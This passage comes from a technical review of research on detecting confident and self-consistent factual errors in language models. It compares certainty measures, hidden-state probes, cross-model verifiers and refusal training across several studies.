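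The model's knowledge could explain another part of the gap. The generic set includes many questions that the tested model cannot answer. The model may have nothing to compare a false answer to these questions with, but the generic probe is still trained on those examples. Restricting the generic set to questions the model can answer, while keeping Mistral's false answers, would remove this difference.

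The generic comparison cannot isolate the cause of the error, since a probe trained on the model's own HK− errors might do better or worse than the generic one on HK+ errors. The low overlap between models offers one way to study cause while keeping the text fixed. If 17% to 28% of one model's HK+ errors recur in another, then the second model knows the fact and answers correctly in the remaining 72% to 83% of cases. In those cases, both models could be given the same question and wrong answer, and the only relevant difference would be that one of them had made the error.

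## Errors made with certainty, 2025

A model can give a wrong answer with high or low certainty, whether or not it has learned the correct fact. A model that hasn't learned the fact may spread its probability over many guesses, or put nearly all of it on one wrong answer, perhaps because its training text repeated a common mistake. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, and a detector that relies only on those signs will miss errors made with certainty, whatever their cause.

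In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues give the four combinations these names:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| HK+ (error despite knowledge) | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
| HK− (error from ignorance) | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

"Uninformed guess" also covers wrong information that the model has memorised. The experiments concern the first cell, certainty misalignment. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) had described the same errors eight months earlier in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, calling them CHOKE (Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence). They studied errors made despite knowledge because ignorance cannot explain them, and left confident errors from ignorance to later work.

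### Three measures and a threshold

Both papers measure certainty in three ways. The simplest is the probability of the answer's first token, after any opener such as "The answer is". The second is the difference in probability between the two most probable first tokens. If these have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the first measure is 0.50 but the second is only 0.05, because another token was almost as probable.

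The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers the same question ten times at temperature 1 and once at 0.1, and a smaller language model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If p is the probability of a group, semantic entropy is the average of −log p. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 0.69 when the model splits evenly between two meanings. Low entropy means high certainty. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high entropy shows that the model is uncertain but not why, so it cannot distinguish a gap in knowledge from some other failure.

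A threshold then separates certain answers from uncertain ones. Simhi and colleagues take equal numbers of errors and correct answers, and choose the threshold that minimises the number of errors above it plus correct answers below it. Equal numbers make the test stricter, because errors are rare in the natural ratio, and using that ratio would lower the threshold and count more errors as certain.

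The probability that counts as "certain" depends on the model. In the examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the three base models gave wrong answers classed as certain with first-token probabilities of only 0.31 to 0.49, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the chat versions. For example, when asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, Mistral-7B-Instruct named Scholastic, the American publisher, under the original prompt, but answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99 under a different prompt.

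### How common certain errors are

*HACK* used 56 realistic requests for help as prompts, in seven groups. Between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors exceeded the certainty threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For Mistral-7B, 17.6% of the errors on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions exceeded it when certainty was measured by first-token probability, compared with 11.2% and 20.0% when it was measured by semantic entropy. About half of the Natural Questions errors that count as certain by first-token probability therefore do not count as certain by semantic entropy.

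These errors are rare as a share of all questions the model knows. In the February paper, a prompt written in the voice of a child with a school project led Mistral-7B to make 691 errors on about 19,600 TriviaQA questions it knew. About 20% of those errors (roughly 140, or 0.7% of the known questions) were above the threshold.

Some errors will score above any such threshold. Suppose the certainty scores of errors and correct answers form two bell curves of equal width, with peaks d standard deviations apart. The best threshold lies halfway between the peaks, and the share of errors above it is Φ(−d/2). A measure with an AUROC of 0.90 would leave 18% of errors above the threshold, and one with an AUROC of 0.80 would leave 28%. The range of 9% to 43% corresponds to AUROCs from 0.97 down to 0.60. Real scores do not follow bell curves, but the percentages mainly describe how well certainty separates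 errors from correct answers, and they do not establish that certain errors are a distinct kind of error.

Incomplete answer keys also inflate the count. Two of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* are arguably correct. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma-2-9B changed its answer from "biodiversity", which the dataset accepts, to "species richness", the standard term in ecology. Asked which actress played the mother in *Lost in Space*, its chat version named Molly Parker, who had the role in the 2018 remake, instead of June Lockhart, who had it in the original series. Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors by filtering out synonyms and near-matches, but a filter on wording cannot catch a second correct answer. Such answers are likely to be concentrated above the certainty threshold, since a model often gives correct answers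 with certainty.

Training a model to follow instructions makes its certainty a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. About 20% of the base Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma-2-27B was as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

### Whether the same errors recur

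To test whether errors made with certainty are specific to one prompt, Simhi and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between those made under the child prompt and those made under the Alice-Bob prompt. They repeated the comparison with random sets of errors of the same size.

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the similarity was 27.4% for certain errors and 3.6% for random sets. It was also above chance for all the other models and certainty measures, and *HACK* found the same across its seven groups of prompts.

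Overlap above chance is weak evidence for a distinct group of errors, because any score that stays fairly stable from one prompt to the next will pick out overlapping sets at both the top and the bottom of its ranking. An appendix compares the two ends. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of the least certain errors of the same size had a similarity of 17.9%, so its excess over chance was about 60% of that for the most certain errors. For Gemma-2-9B on Natural Questions, the two ends were nearly equal, at 26.5% and 23.4%. The evidence for a distinct group is stronger in chat models. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the similarity was 36.5% for the most certain errors, 14.4% for the least certain and 8.0% for random sets.

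The only other distinguishing feature the papers report is that errors made with certainty tend to begin with shorter tokens. The pattern held for first-token probability and for the other measures of certainty, and Simhi and colleagues do not explain it. First-token probability might overstate certainty for short tokens, because a short token can start many different answers and its probability is the total for all of them, but this would not explain the pattern in the other measures.

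### Which detectors catch them

*HACK* tests three kinds of method on errors that a model makes with certainty despite knowing the correct answer. Each method should lead the model to withhold or correct the wrong answer, and its score is the share of these errors for which the model does so. The strict score counts only errors that all three measures of certainty classify as certain, and the looser score counts errors that at least one does.

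The certainty-based methods sample several answers and withhold the response if the samples vary too much or have low probability. The prompt-based methods, which apply only to the chat models, either ask the model to reflect on its answer or use null-shot prompting, which instructs it to consult examples that do not exist. The third kind is a linear probe applied to the last token at layer 15.

Averaged over six models, the probe did best on high-certainty errors, followed by the certainty-based methods and then the prompts. The certainty-based methods had high accuracy on errors overall, which hid their weakness on these errors. This ranking is partly built into the test, because the errors were chosen for high certainty and the certainty-based methods flag low certainty, even if they measure it somewhat differently. The probe's result is more informative. It did only slightly worse on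 high-certainty errors than on errors overall, so the hidden state contains signs of error that these uncertainty measures miss.

Simhi and colleagues then trained a second probe, with errors made with certainty as 65% of the errors in its training data. It beat the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points. The gain supports the idea that a probe catches more of the errors that are common in its training data, but it is small given how much the training data changed. If errors made with certainty normally make up 20% of all errors, raising them to 65% gives each one about seven times its former weight relative to the other errors. One possible reason for the small gain is that certain and uncertain errors already share much of their direction in the hidden states, so the new training data would add little. Another is that errors made with certainty lie close to correct answers, so no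 choice of weights separates the two well.

The score also counts only the errors a method catches, so a probe that flags more answers of every kind will score higher. It has to be read together with accuracy on correct answers, which *HACK* also reports. Every error in this experiment was made despite knowledge, so the result concerns the mix of certain and uncertain errors and does not show what would happen if the share of HK− errors changed.

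### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted errors only by whether the model repeated them. Each model answered a question once greedily and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if even one differed. To compare meanings, they used a model that tests whether two answers imply each other.

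Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters were tested on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two datasets for each model and question set, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. The two datasets matched in number of errors and in number of correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B marked the answers against the reference, and the team removed refusals.

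They tested four types of detector:

- Average log-probability uses the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.
- P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability of "True".
- Semantic entropy uses ten samples at temperature 0.5.
- The probe is a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the last token, at whichever layer works best on validation data.

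The table gives the average AUROC over both question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with the lowest and highest of the eight scores in brackets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) |
| P(True) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) |
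| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) |

Semantic entropy relies on disagreement between samples, and it fails here because the errors were selected for consistent answers. Their entropy is close to 0, so no correct answer can score meaningfully lower. If 90% of correct answers are equally consistent, they tie with the errors, and the other 10% have higher entropy and are ranked as more likely to be wrong. The AUROC is then 0.45, close to the observed average.

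No such rule limits the probe, but it still detects self-consistent errors less well than inconsistent ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.93 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. The drop ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 across the eight comparisons and was usually larger when the probe had been trained on the other question set.

Mislabelled answers probably explain only a small part of the drop in average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.81. Correct answers marked as errors give an AUROC of about 0.5, so about a quarter of the supposed self-consistent errors would have to be correct to account for the whole drop. Tan and colleagues found one wrong label in 300 when they checked by hand, although such a check can miss gaps in the reference answers.

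Tan and colleagues tested each probe on the kind of error it was trained on, so the lower scores for self-consistent errors reflect a weaker signal rather than poor transfer. In the toy model, self-consistent errors (AUROC 0.81) are about 1.2 standard deviations from correct answers, and inconsistent errors (AUROC 0.91) are about 1.9. The published scores do not show how well a probe trained on inconsistent errors would detect self-consistent ones.

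### Reading the answer with a second model

Tan and colleagues' remedy, the cross-model probe, adds a second model called the verifier. It receives the question and the first model's answer and processes them once, without writing anything. A separate probe reads the verifier's hidden state at the end of the answer, and the final score combines the two:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier

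The team used validation data to choose the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B, except for that model's own answers, where it was Llama-3.1-70B.

On self-consistent errors, the combined score raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other set. AUROC on inconsistent errors rose by about 0.03. The gap between the two kinds of error narrowed but remained.

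The method should help because models rarely repeat each other's self-consistent errors. The verifiers tested made the same error in 5.4% to 28.7% of cases. In the other cases, the verifier may encode the correct fact, or at least not favor the first model's wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues also scored the verifier's probe alone, and the results help explain the gain. The answers below are from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, where that model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on self-consistent errors.

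| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined score | Weight on verifier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

With a large verifier, nearly all of the gain comes from the verifier alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the final detector did not use the model that had written the answer. A larger model's extra knowledge would help detect both errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge. With the 3-billion-parameter verifiers, the combination beat each probe alone, so the two models must make partly different mistakes. That gain is only 0.01 to 0.02, and averaging two imperfect probes can produce some of it by cancelling their random errors.

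### Ignorance or unused knowledge

Tan and colleagues' labels do not show how many self-consistent errors come from ignorance, because all 16 answers respond to the same prompt. A self-consistent error could be an error from ignorance (HK−) or an error made with certainty despite knowledge (HK+).

Tan and colleagues discuss two examples and regard the causes of both as unsettled. In one, the model answers "aluminum" when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, which is magnesium. Web pages repeat this mistake, so the model may have learned it from them. In the other, the model confuses a new moon with a full moon. In both cases, the model could also contain the correct fact and give it under another prompt.

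*HACK* reports counts that allow a rough estimate of the share of self-consistent errors that are HK+. Llama-3.1-8B had 7,356 HK− errors on TriviaQA, and the realistic prompts caused errors on 5.2% of the 15,829 questions it knew, or about 825. If both kinds of error were equally likely to be self-consistent, about 10% of the self-consistent errors would be HK+. If HK+ errors were three times as likely to be self-consistent, the share would be about 25%. On Natural Questions, equal likelihood gives about 5%. These estimates suggest that most self-consistent errors would count as ignorance under the six-answer test, though the rates come from a different model version and different prompts.

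Many of these HK− errors are unlikely to be blind guesses, because a model with no information about the subject would probably give varied answers. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a related prediction, that checks based on eight samples would miss wrong formulas for obscure molecules because all the samples would agree, but this did not happen. Self-consistent errors may come more from something the model has learned, such as a misconception or a strong association with the subject. Cheang and colleagues also report low output entropy for errors driven by associations.

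*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) offers a more pessimistic reading, taking confident errors and the poor generalisation of probes as evidence that models' hidden states often lack the information needed to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The probe scores support a weaker claim. An AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some of this information, but less than for inconsistent errors. These scores may also average over a large difference between HK+ and HK− errors, with the probe detecting one type fairly well and mostly missing the other.

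Testing the self-consistent errors with the six-answer test, or with a set of reworded questions, would separate those groups. The result would still depend on the wordings tried. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* notes that adding more wordings can show that an apparent case of ignorance is an error the model can correct.

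## Errors that follow the path of factual recall, October 2025 to April 2026

A model may confidently repeat a wrong answer because its training text linked that answer strongly to the subject of the question. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination and argue that the model produces it through the same internal steps as a correct answer. When the model completes the sentence about the unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", her name contributes little to the answer, and they call the error an unassociated hallucination. If they are right, detectors that read hidden states should catch most unassociated errors and miss many associated ones.

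The association can mislead people too. The paper gives "Chicago" as an example of a correct answer for the city where Obama studied. He taught law there, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Sorting errors by blocking the subject

Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each asks for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth in a fixed wording, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B answered using greedy decoding. A program compared the name or date in each answer with the recorded one, and another language model judged the answers that did not match.

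To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt twice. The second time, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens, so that later tokens could not draw on the name. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities had shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average. KL(P, M) is the average of log(P/M), with each possible token weighted by its probability under P. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when no token has a nonzero probability in both. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 and one other city 0.1. The divergence is 0.53 if blocking the subject lowers the probability of "Chicago" to 0.1, and 0.05 if it lowers it only to 0.7.

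A wrong answer counts as associated if its shift exceeds the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. Mistral-7B's counts were similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

The rule divides a continuous scale in two, so errors just above and just below the threshold may differ very little. The threshold is also high, because about half of the correct answers would fall below it if their shifts were spread evenly around their average. The unassociated group can therefore include errors that depend on the subject about as much as many correct answers do.

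### Traces inside the model

Cheang and colleagues measured each of the three steps of recall, from enriching the subject to extracting the answer. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the subject's hidden state, relative to correct answers | 1 | about 1 | about 0.95 in layers 10–15 |
| Attention flow from subject to last token | strong | strong | weaker |
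| Cosine similarity of last-token states, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Silhouette score against correct answers | – | 0.002 | 0.397 |
| Share of answers about the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The first row compares the average length (the norm) of the hidden states at the subject's tokens. Names that a model has often seen in training tend to produce longer hidden states. Cheang and colleagues trace this to the MLPs, whose weights amplify some input directions more than others. The subjects' hidden states lay more along the more strongly amplified directions for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors. However, the difference in length is only about 5%.

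Cosine similarity measures how closely the last-token states in a group point in the same direction. In early layers it was about 0.9 for all three groups. By layer 25 of 32, the states for correct answers and associated errors had spread out, each shaped by its own subject, while those for unassociated errors stayed closer together.

The silhouette score compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means the groups overlap. By another measure, the centres of correct answers and unassociated errors were slightly farther apart than the combined spread of the two groups. For associated errors, the distance was only about 7% of the combined spread.

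Popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, separates the groups in a similar way. About one error in a hundred was associated among the least popular subjects, compared with nearly three in ten among the most popular. Cheang and colleagues point out that people may ask mostly about well-known subjects, in which case associated errors would make up more of what users see than of this dataset.

### Which differences follow from the sorting rule

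Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in attention flow is expected, since they used that flow to define the groups. They regard two further tests as independent support. They corrupted the hidden states of the subject in one test and of the last token in the other, and again measured the shift in the output. Both tests showed large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and smaller effects on unassociated errors.

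The test on the subject's hidden states is only partly independent of the test that cuts off information from the subject. That information can reach the last token only through attention, so if cutting it off entirely hardly changes the output, corrupting it at the source will usually not change much either.

The clustering of unassociated errors probably also follows from the rule. When attention to the subject is blocked, the last token receives nearly the same information from all prompts with the same wording, so the model gives them nearly the same output. An error counts as unassociated when the model's normal output is already close to that shared output, and last-token states that lead to similar outputs tend to be similar themselves. The same reasoning applies to the finding that unassociated errors have high entropy, because without a strong contribution from the subject, the model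 spreads its probability over many common names.

The length of the subject's hidden state and the subject's popularity are better evidence, because the sorting rule uses neither. Both indicate that the model has learned more about the subjects of associated errors, but not whether it has learned the particular fact.

The overlap between associated errors and correct answers does not follow from the rule either, but the silhouette score exaggerates it. For example, a linear probe can reach an AUROC of 0.93 on two round clouds in 100 dimensions whose centres are 2.1 standard deviations apart. Their silhouette score is only about 0.01, because random scatter in the other 99 dimensions dominates the distances. A score of 0.002 is therefore compatible with good detection, and only a trained probe can show how much the groups overlap in the direction that best separates them.

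### Detection with separate training sets

For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each, with five random splits. They used three internal signals: the hidden state at the subject's last token, the attention from the last token to the subject, and the last-token state in the final layer. They also tried two signals that need no access to hidden states, the answer's probability and the subject's popularity. The table gives the average AUROC.

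| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last-token hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Two of the Mistral rows in the main table differ from the paper's appendix, where the subject probe scores 0.59 and 0.89 and popularity scores 0.57 and 0.81. The appendix's popularity figures match the main table's subject probe figures, which suggests a misplaced row, but swapping the two rows does not resolve the remaining differences. The gap between the two kinds of error is large in both versions.

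Each of these probes was tested on the kind of error it was trained on, so the 0.69 reflects weak separation rather than poor transfer. In the toy model, the separation is 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 for unassociated errors.

The weak separation makes the detector hard to use. With a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe on Llama caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. At those rates, it would flag about 850 of the dataset's 1,406 associated errors, along with more than 1,100 correct answers.

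Popularity alone, measured by page views, reached 0.87 on Llama's unassociated errors, only 0.06 below the last-token probe. On associated errors, the probe's lead over popularity was 0.21. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes the related point that a high score from hidden states does not show that they add anything unless they are compared with a detector that combines several kinds of information from the output.

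Sampling several answers detected associated errors somewhat better than answer probability did. With five samples at temperature 0.7, a consistency score reached 0.62 on associated errors and 0.84 on unassociated ones, and the figures for Mistral were almost the same. If the model had repeated every associated error, the score would have been about 0.5 or lower, so associated errors overlap with Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors but are not identical to them.

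### A possible artefact in the score of 0.69

The threshold makes even the modest result for associated errors harder to interpret. Blocking the subject produces an above-average shift for all of these errors, but the correct answers used for comparison include some with below-average shifts. A probe could therefore partly separate the two groups by measuring how much an answer depends on its subject, without detecting whether the answer is wrong.

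Suppose half of the correct answers lie on each side of the threshold and, on each side, the shifts of errors and correct answers follow the same distribution. A detector that treats a smaller shift as a sign of error then ranks an unassociated error above every correct answer in the upper half and, on average, above half of those in the lower half, so its AUROC on unassociated errors is 0.75. Its AUROC on associated errors is 0.25, but a probe trained on those errors would learn the reverse rule and score 0.75 on them.

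The observed 0.69 is below that, so the sorting rule could in principle account for all of it, and for part of the 0.93 on unassociated errors. Testing associated errors only against correct answers with an equally large shift would remove this problem and test more fairly whether the hidden state contains any information about truth once reliance on the subject is equal.

Other parts of the setup may also have lowered the score. A linear probe fitted on 2,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions can overfit, especially when the errors are this varied. The probe also read only the final layer. In the analysis of hidden states, "last token" means the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. If the detector read the same position, its input did not include the hidden state at the answer itself, where Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal on TriviaQA.

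### Training on a mixture

Cheang and colleagues also trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of both kinds. They report that adding associated errors to the training set lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The mixed set also held fewer unassociated errors, so two things changed at once. The drop is larger than the toy model would predict. If unassociated errors lie 2.1 standard deviations from correct answers, and associated errors lie 0.7 away in a perpendicular direction, a probe that points from the correct answers to the centre of an even mixture of the two still scores 0.92 on unassociated errors. The probe would have to turn about 55 degrees away from the direction of unassociated errors for that score to fall to 0.80. Probes that concentrate on hard cases near the boundary might turn that far, since most of those cases would be associated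 errors.

Even without interference, one would expect a score of about 0.8 on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of error, because 0.93 and 0.69 average to 0.81. The result is evidence of interference only if it refers to unassociated errors alone, as Cheang and colleagues say it does.

### Refusal training as a test of transfer

Cheang and colleagues report no score for a probe trained on one kind of error and tested on the other. Their closest experiment is on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with one of ten refusals, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They trained a second copy the same way on associated errors, then tested both copies on 200 new examples from each group.

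| | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unassociated errors | 82% | 28% |
| Trained on associated errors | 23.5% | 33% |

The first copy refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors, but this is not evidence of transfer, because it also refused 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Training seems to have taught it to recognise something that associated errors and correct answers both lack, such as an unfamiliar subject.

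The difference is smaller in the second column, where direct training on associated errors raised the refusal rate only from 28% to 33%. That is ten answers in 200, which is within the range of chance. By the standard of the four-score table, unassociated training lost little on associated errors, because even direct training caught few of them. The probe results suggest that more of these errors could be detected. In the toy model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 that flags 29.5% of correct answers catches 56% of the errors, twice as many as the first copy refused. This comparison is uncertain, though, because part of that 0.69 may come from the sorting rule.

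The first column is more informative about transfer. The model trained on associated errors refused 23.5% of unassociated errors, against 33% of associated ones. If both kinds of error lay in the same direction, with associated errors closer to correct answers, the model should have refused unassociated errors more often. The result therefore counts against a single error direction and in favour of different directions, at least in what refusal training picks up. The reverse rule described above would have the same effect, because a model that learned to refuse when an answer depends heavily on the subject would refuse few unassociated errors.

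Refusal training changes weights throughout the model, so it is not a direct substitute for testing a probe. A refusal rate also depends on how readily the trained model refuses in general. The paper's text gives the refusal rate for correct answers only for the first copy. The second copy's 23.5% refusal rate on unassociated errors would be a modest success if it refused very few correct answers, but if it refused about a quarter of those too, it learned almost nothing about unassociated errors.

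The experiment also illustrates how a remedy aimed at one kind of error changes the mix of those that remain. If the first copy's rates held for all 12,293 questions, it would answer about 2,470 correctly, about 1,030 fewer than the original model, and make about 1,330 unassociated and 1,010 associated errors. Correct answers would rise from 29% to 51% of the answers it gives. Associated errors would rise from 16% to 43% of all errors, so a detector that misses them would do worse on this model than on the original.

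### Associated errors and missing facts

A model that makes an associated error may not know the correct answer. The sorting rule measures whether the subject influenced the answer, while the six-answer test measures whether the model ever gets the fact right. Their results can form four combinations.

| | Model holds the fact | Model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Associated error | "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, from a model that elsewhere answers "Honolulu" | Roy Keane as Manchester United's longest-serving captain |
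| Unassociated error | a wrong answer that continues a pattern of false examples and ignores the subject | "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's birthplace |

Cheang and colleagues asked each question once, so the sizes of the four groups are unknown and can only be estimated roughly. Simhi and colleagues' milder prompts made models miss 4% to 14% of the questions they knew, depending on the dataset. If the fixed wordings made Llama-3-8B miss 5% of the facts it held, its 3,506 correct answers would imply about 185 errors made despite knowledge. Even if all of those were associated, they would be 13% of the associated errors, or 41% at a miss rate of 14%. A bare sentence to complete may cause more misses than Simhi and colleagues' prompts did, but most associated errors could well be HK− errors about familiar people.

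A name can also influence an answer when the model knows nothing about the person. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studies errors that come from superficial links in the training data, such as the one between surnames and nationality. A model asked for the father of someone it doesn't know could use the surname to guess a likely first name. Blocking the subject would remove that clue and shift the output, so the rule might class a guess as an associated error. Such guesses seem to have rarely crossed the threshold in this dataset, since only 1% of answers about the least popular subjects were associated errors.

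One way to separate errors from ignorance from errors made despite knowledge is to look for the correct answer inside the model. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried this on facts from PopQA with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They took the hidden state just before the model answers and checked whether, in the middle layers, the first token of the correct answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. They decoded the state in three ways and compared their trained probe with a control trained on random labels. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could read the correct token from the state even though the model chose another.

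They then raised the final layer's support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this made the correct token the top choice in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong. A readable first token is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct answer under another prompt, but applying the method to associated errors would give a first indication of how many involve a fact the model holds.

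Another reason for caution about the numbers is that they come from only four relations, all about people. The answer is a relative's name in three of them and a date in the fourth. A last-token state holds a lot of information about the prompt's wording, so if correct answers and errors are unevenly spread over the relations, a probe can score higher by recognising the relation. Errors about chemistry or geography may also split differently between the two kinds.

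### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) made their conclusion more cautious between versions of their paper. In October 2025, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* concluded that models' hidden states encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness. The version published in July 2026, in a conference volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has a question as its title and says that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. The counts and refusal rates are the same in both versions.

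The evidence better supports the weaker claim. A low score from linear probes at a few positions cannot show that hidden states in general contain no information about truth. Marks and Tegmark, using prepared statements, and Simhi and colleagues, studying HK+ errors, found differences between true and false answers even when the model knew the subject.

Work on familiarity supports the recall reading. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Simple measures of how concentrated the activations were at the end of the question separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The separation was nearly perfect even in the smallest model, which under a strict standard answered consistently and correctly about none of the 42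 famous athletes, compared with 19 for the largest model.

Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. Where both groups had at least eight athletes, linear probes scored from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and on how strictly Brzezinka defined a correct answer. The highest score came from a test in which the largest model got only nine athletes wrong. The errors about famous athletes only loosely resemble associated errors, because the subjects are familiar but many of the errors are invented achievements added to a correct description.

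In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, a follow-up on twelve models, Brzezinka (2026) found that the familiarity signal still helped to predict errors in two models after he accounted for popularity and type of subject, so it is not just a stand-in for page views. Detectors that read the finished answer predicted errors better on average, which suggests that the answer's hidden states contain something beyond familiarity with the subject.

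The follow-up also offers a possible explanation for the refusal results. In Gemma-4-12B, shifting the hidden state towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known subjects from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way lowered the rate for unknown subjects from 73% to zero. If refusal training on unassociated errors mostly strengthens this existing link between unfamiliarity and refusal, it would not affect errors about familiar people.

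*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* reports similar behavior in errors from spurious correlations. Models made these errors confidently, and larger models did not make fewer. Neither confidence filters nor probes on internal states detected the errors reliably, and they persisted after refusal training. The paper combines controlled experiments on synthetic data with tests of open and proprietary models, including GPT-5, so the problem extends beyond family relations in two open models.

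Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, found strong links between people and keywords behind correct answers as well as wrong ones. Errors occur when the link to the wrong answer outweighs the evidence for the right one. The extraction failures that Yu and colleagues identified fit this pattern, but in enrichment failures the subject had only weak ties to either answer.

### Two sources for a probe's verdict

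*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to counter-evidence, and it examines what the probe itself relies on. Luo and colleagues trained probes on twelve models and four question sets, then blocked attention from the key words of the question and ran the probes again. They call cases where the probe's prediction flipped question-anchored, and cases where it stayed the same answer-anchored. Predictions in the answer-anchored cases also changed little when the model was given only the answer.

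Question-anchored cases involved more popular subjects and more correct answers. Luo and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in two ways, drawing on the question when they know the fact and on patterns in the answer when they do not. A probe could predict which way applied from the unaltered hidden state, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in three models. Using a separate probe for each way, weighted by that prediction, raised detection scores on Llama-3-8B from 0.89 to 0.92 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.75 on Natural Questions. A pair of unspecialised probes gained at most about 0.02 on any of the four question sets.

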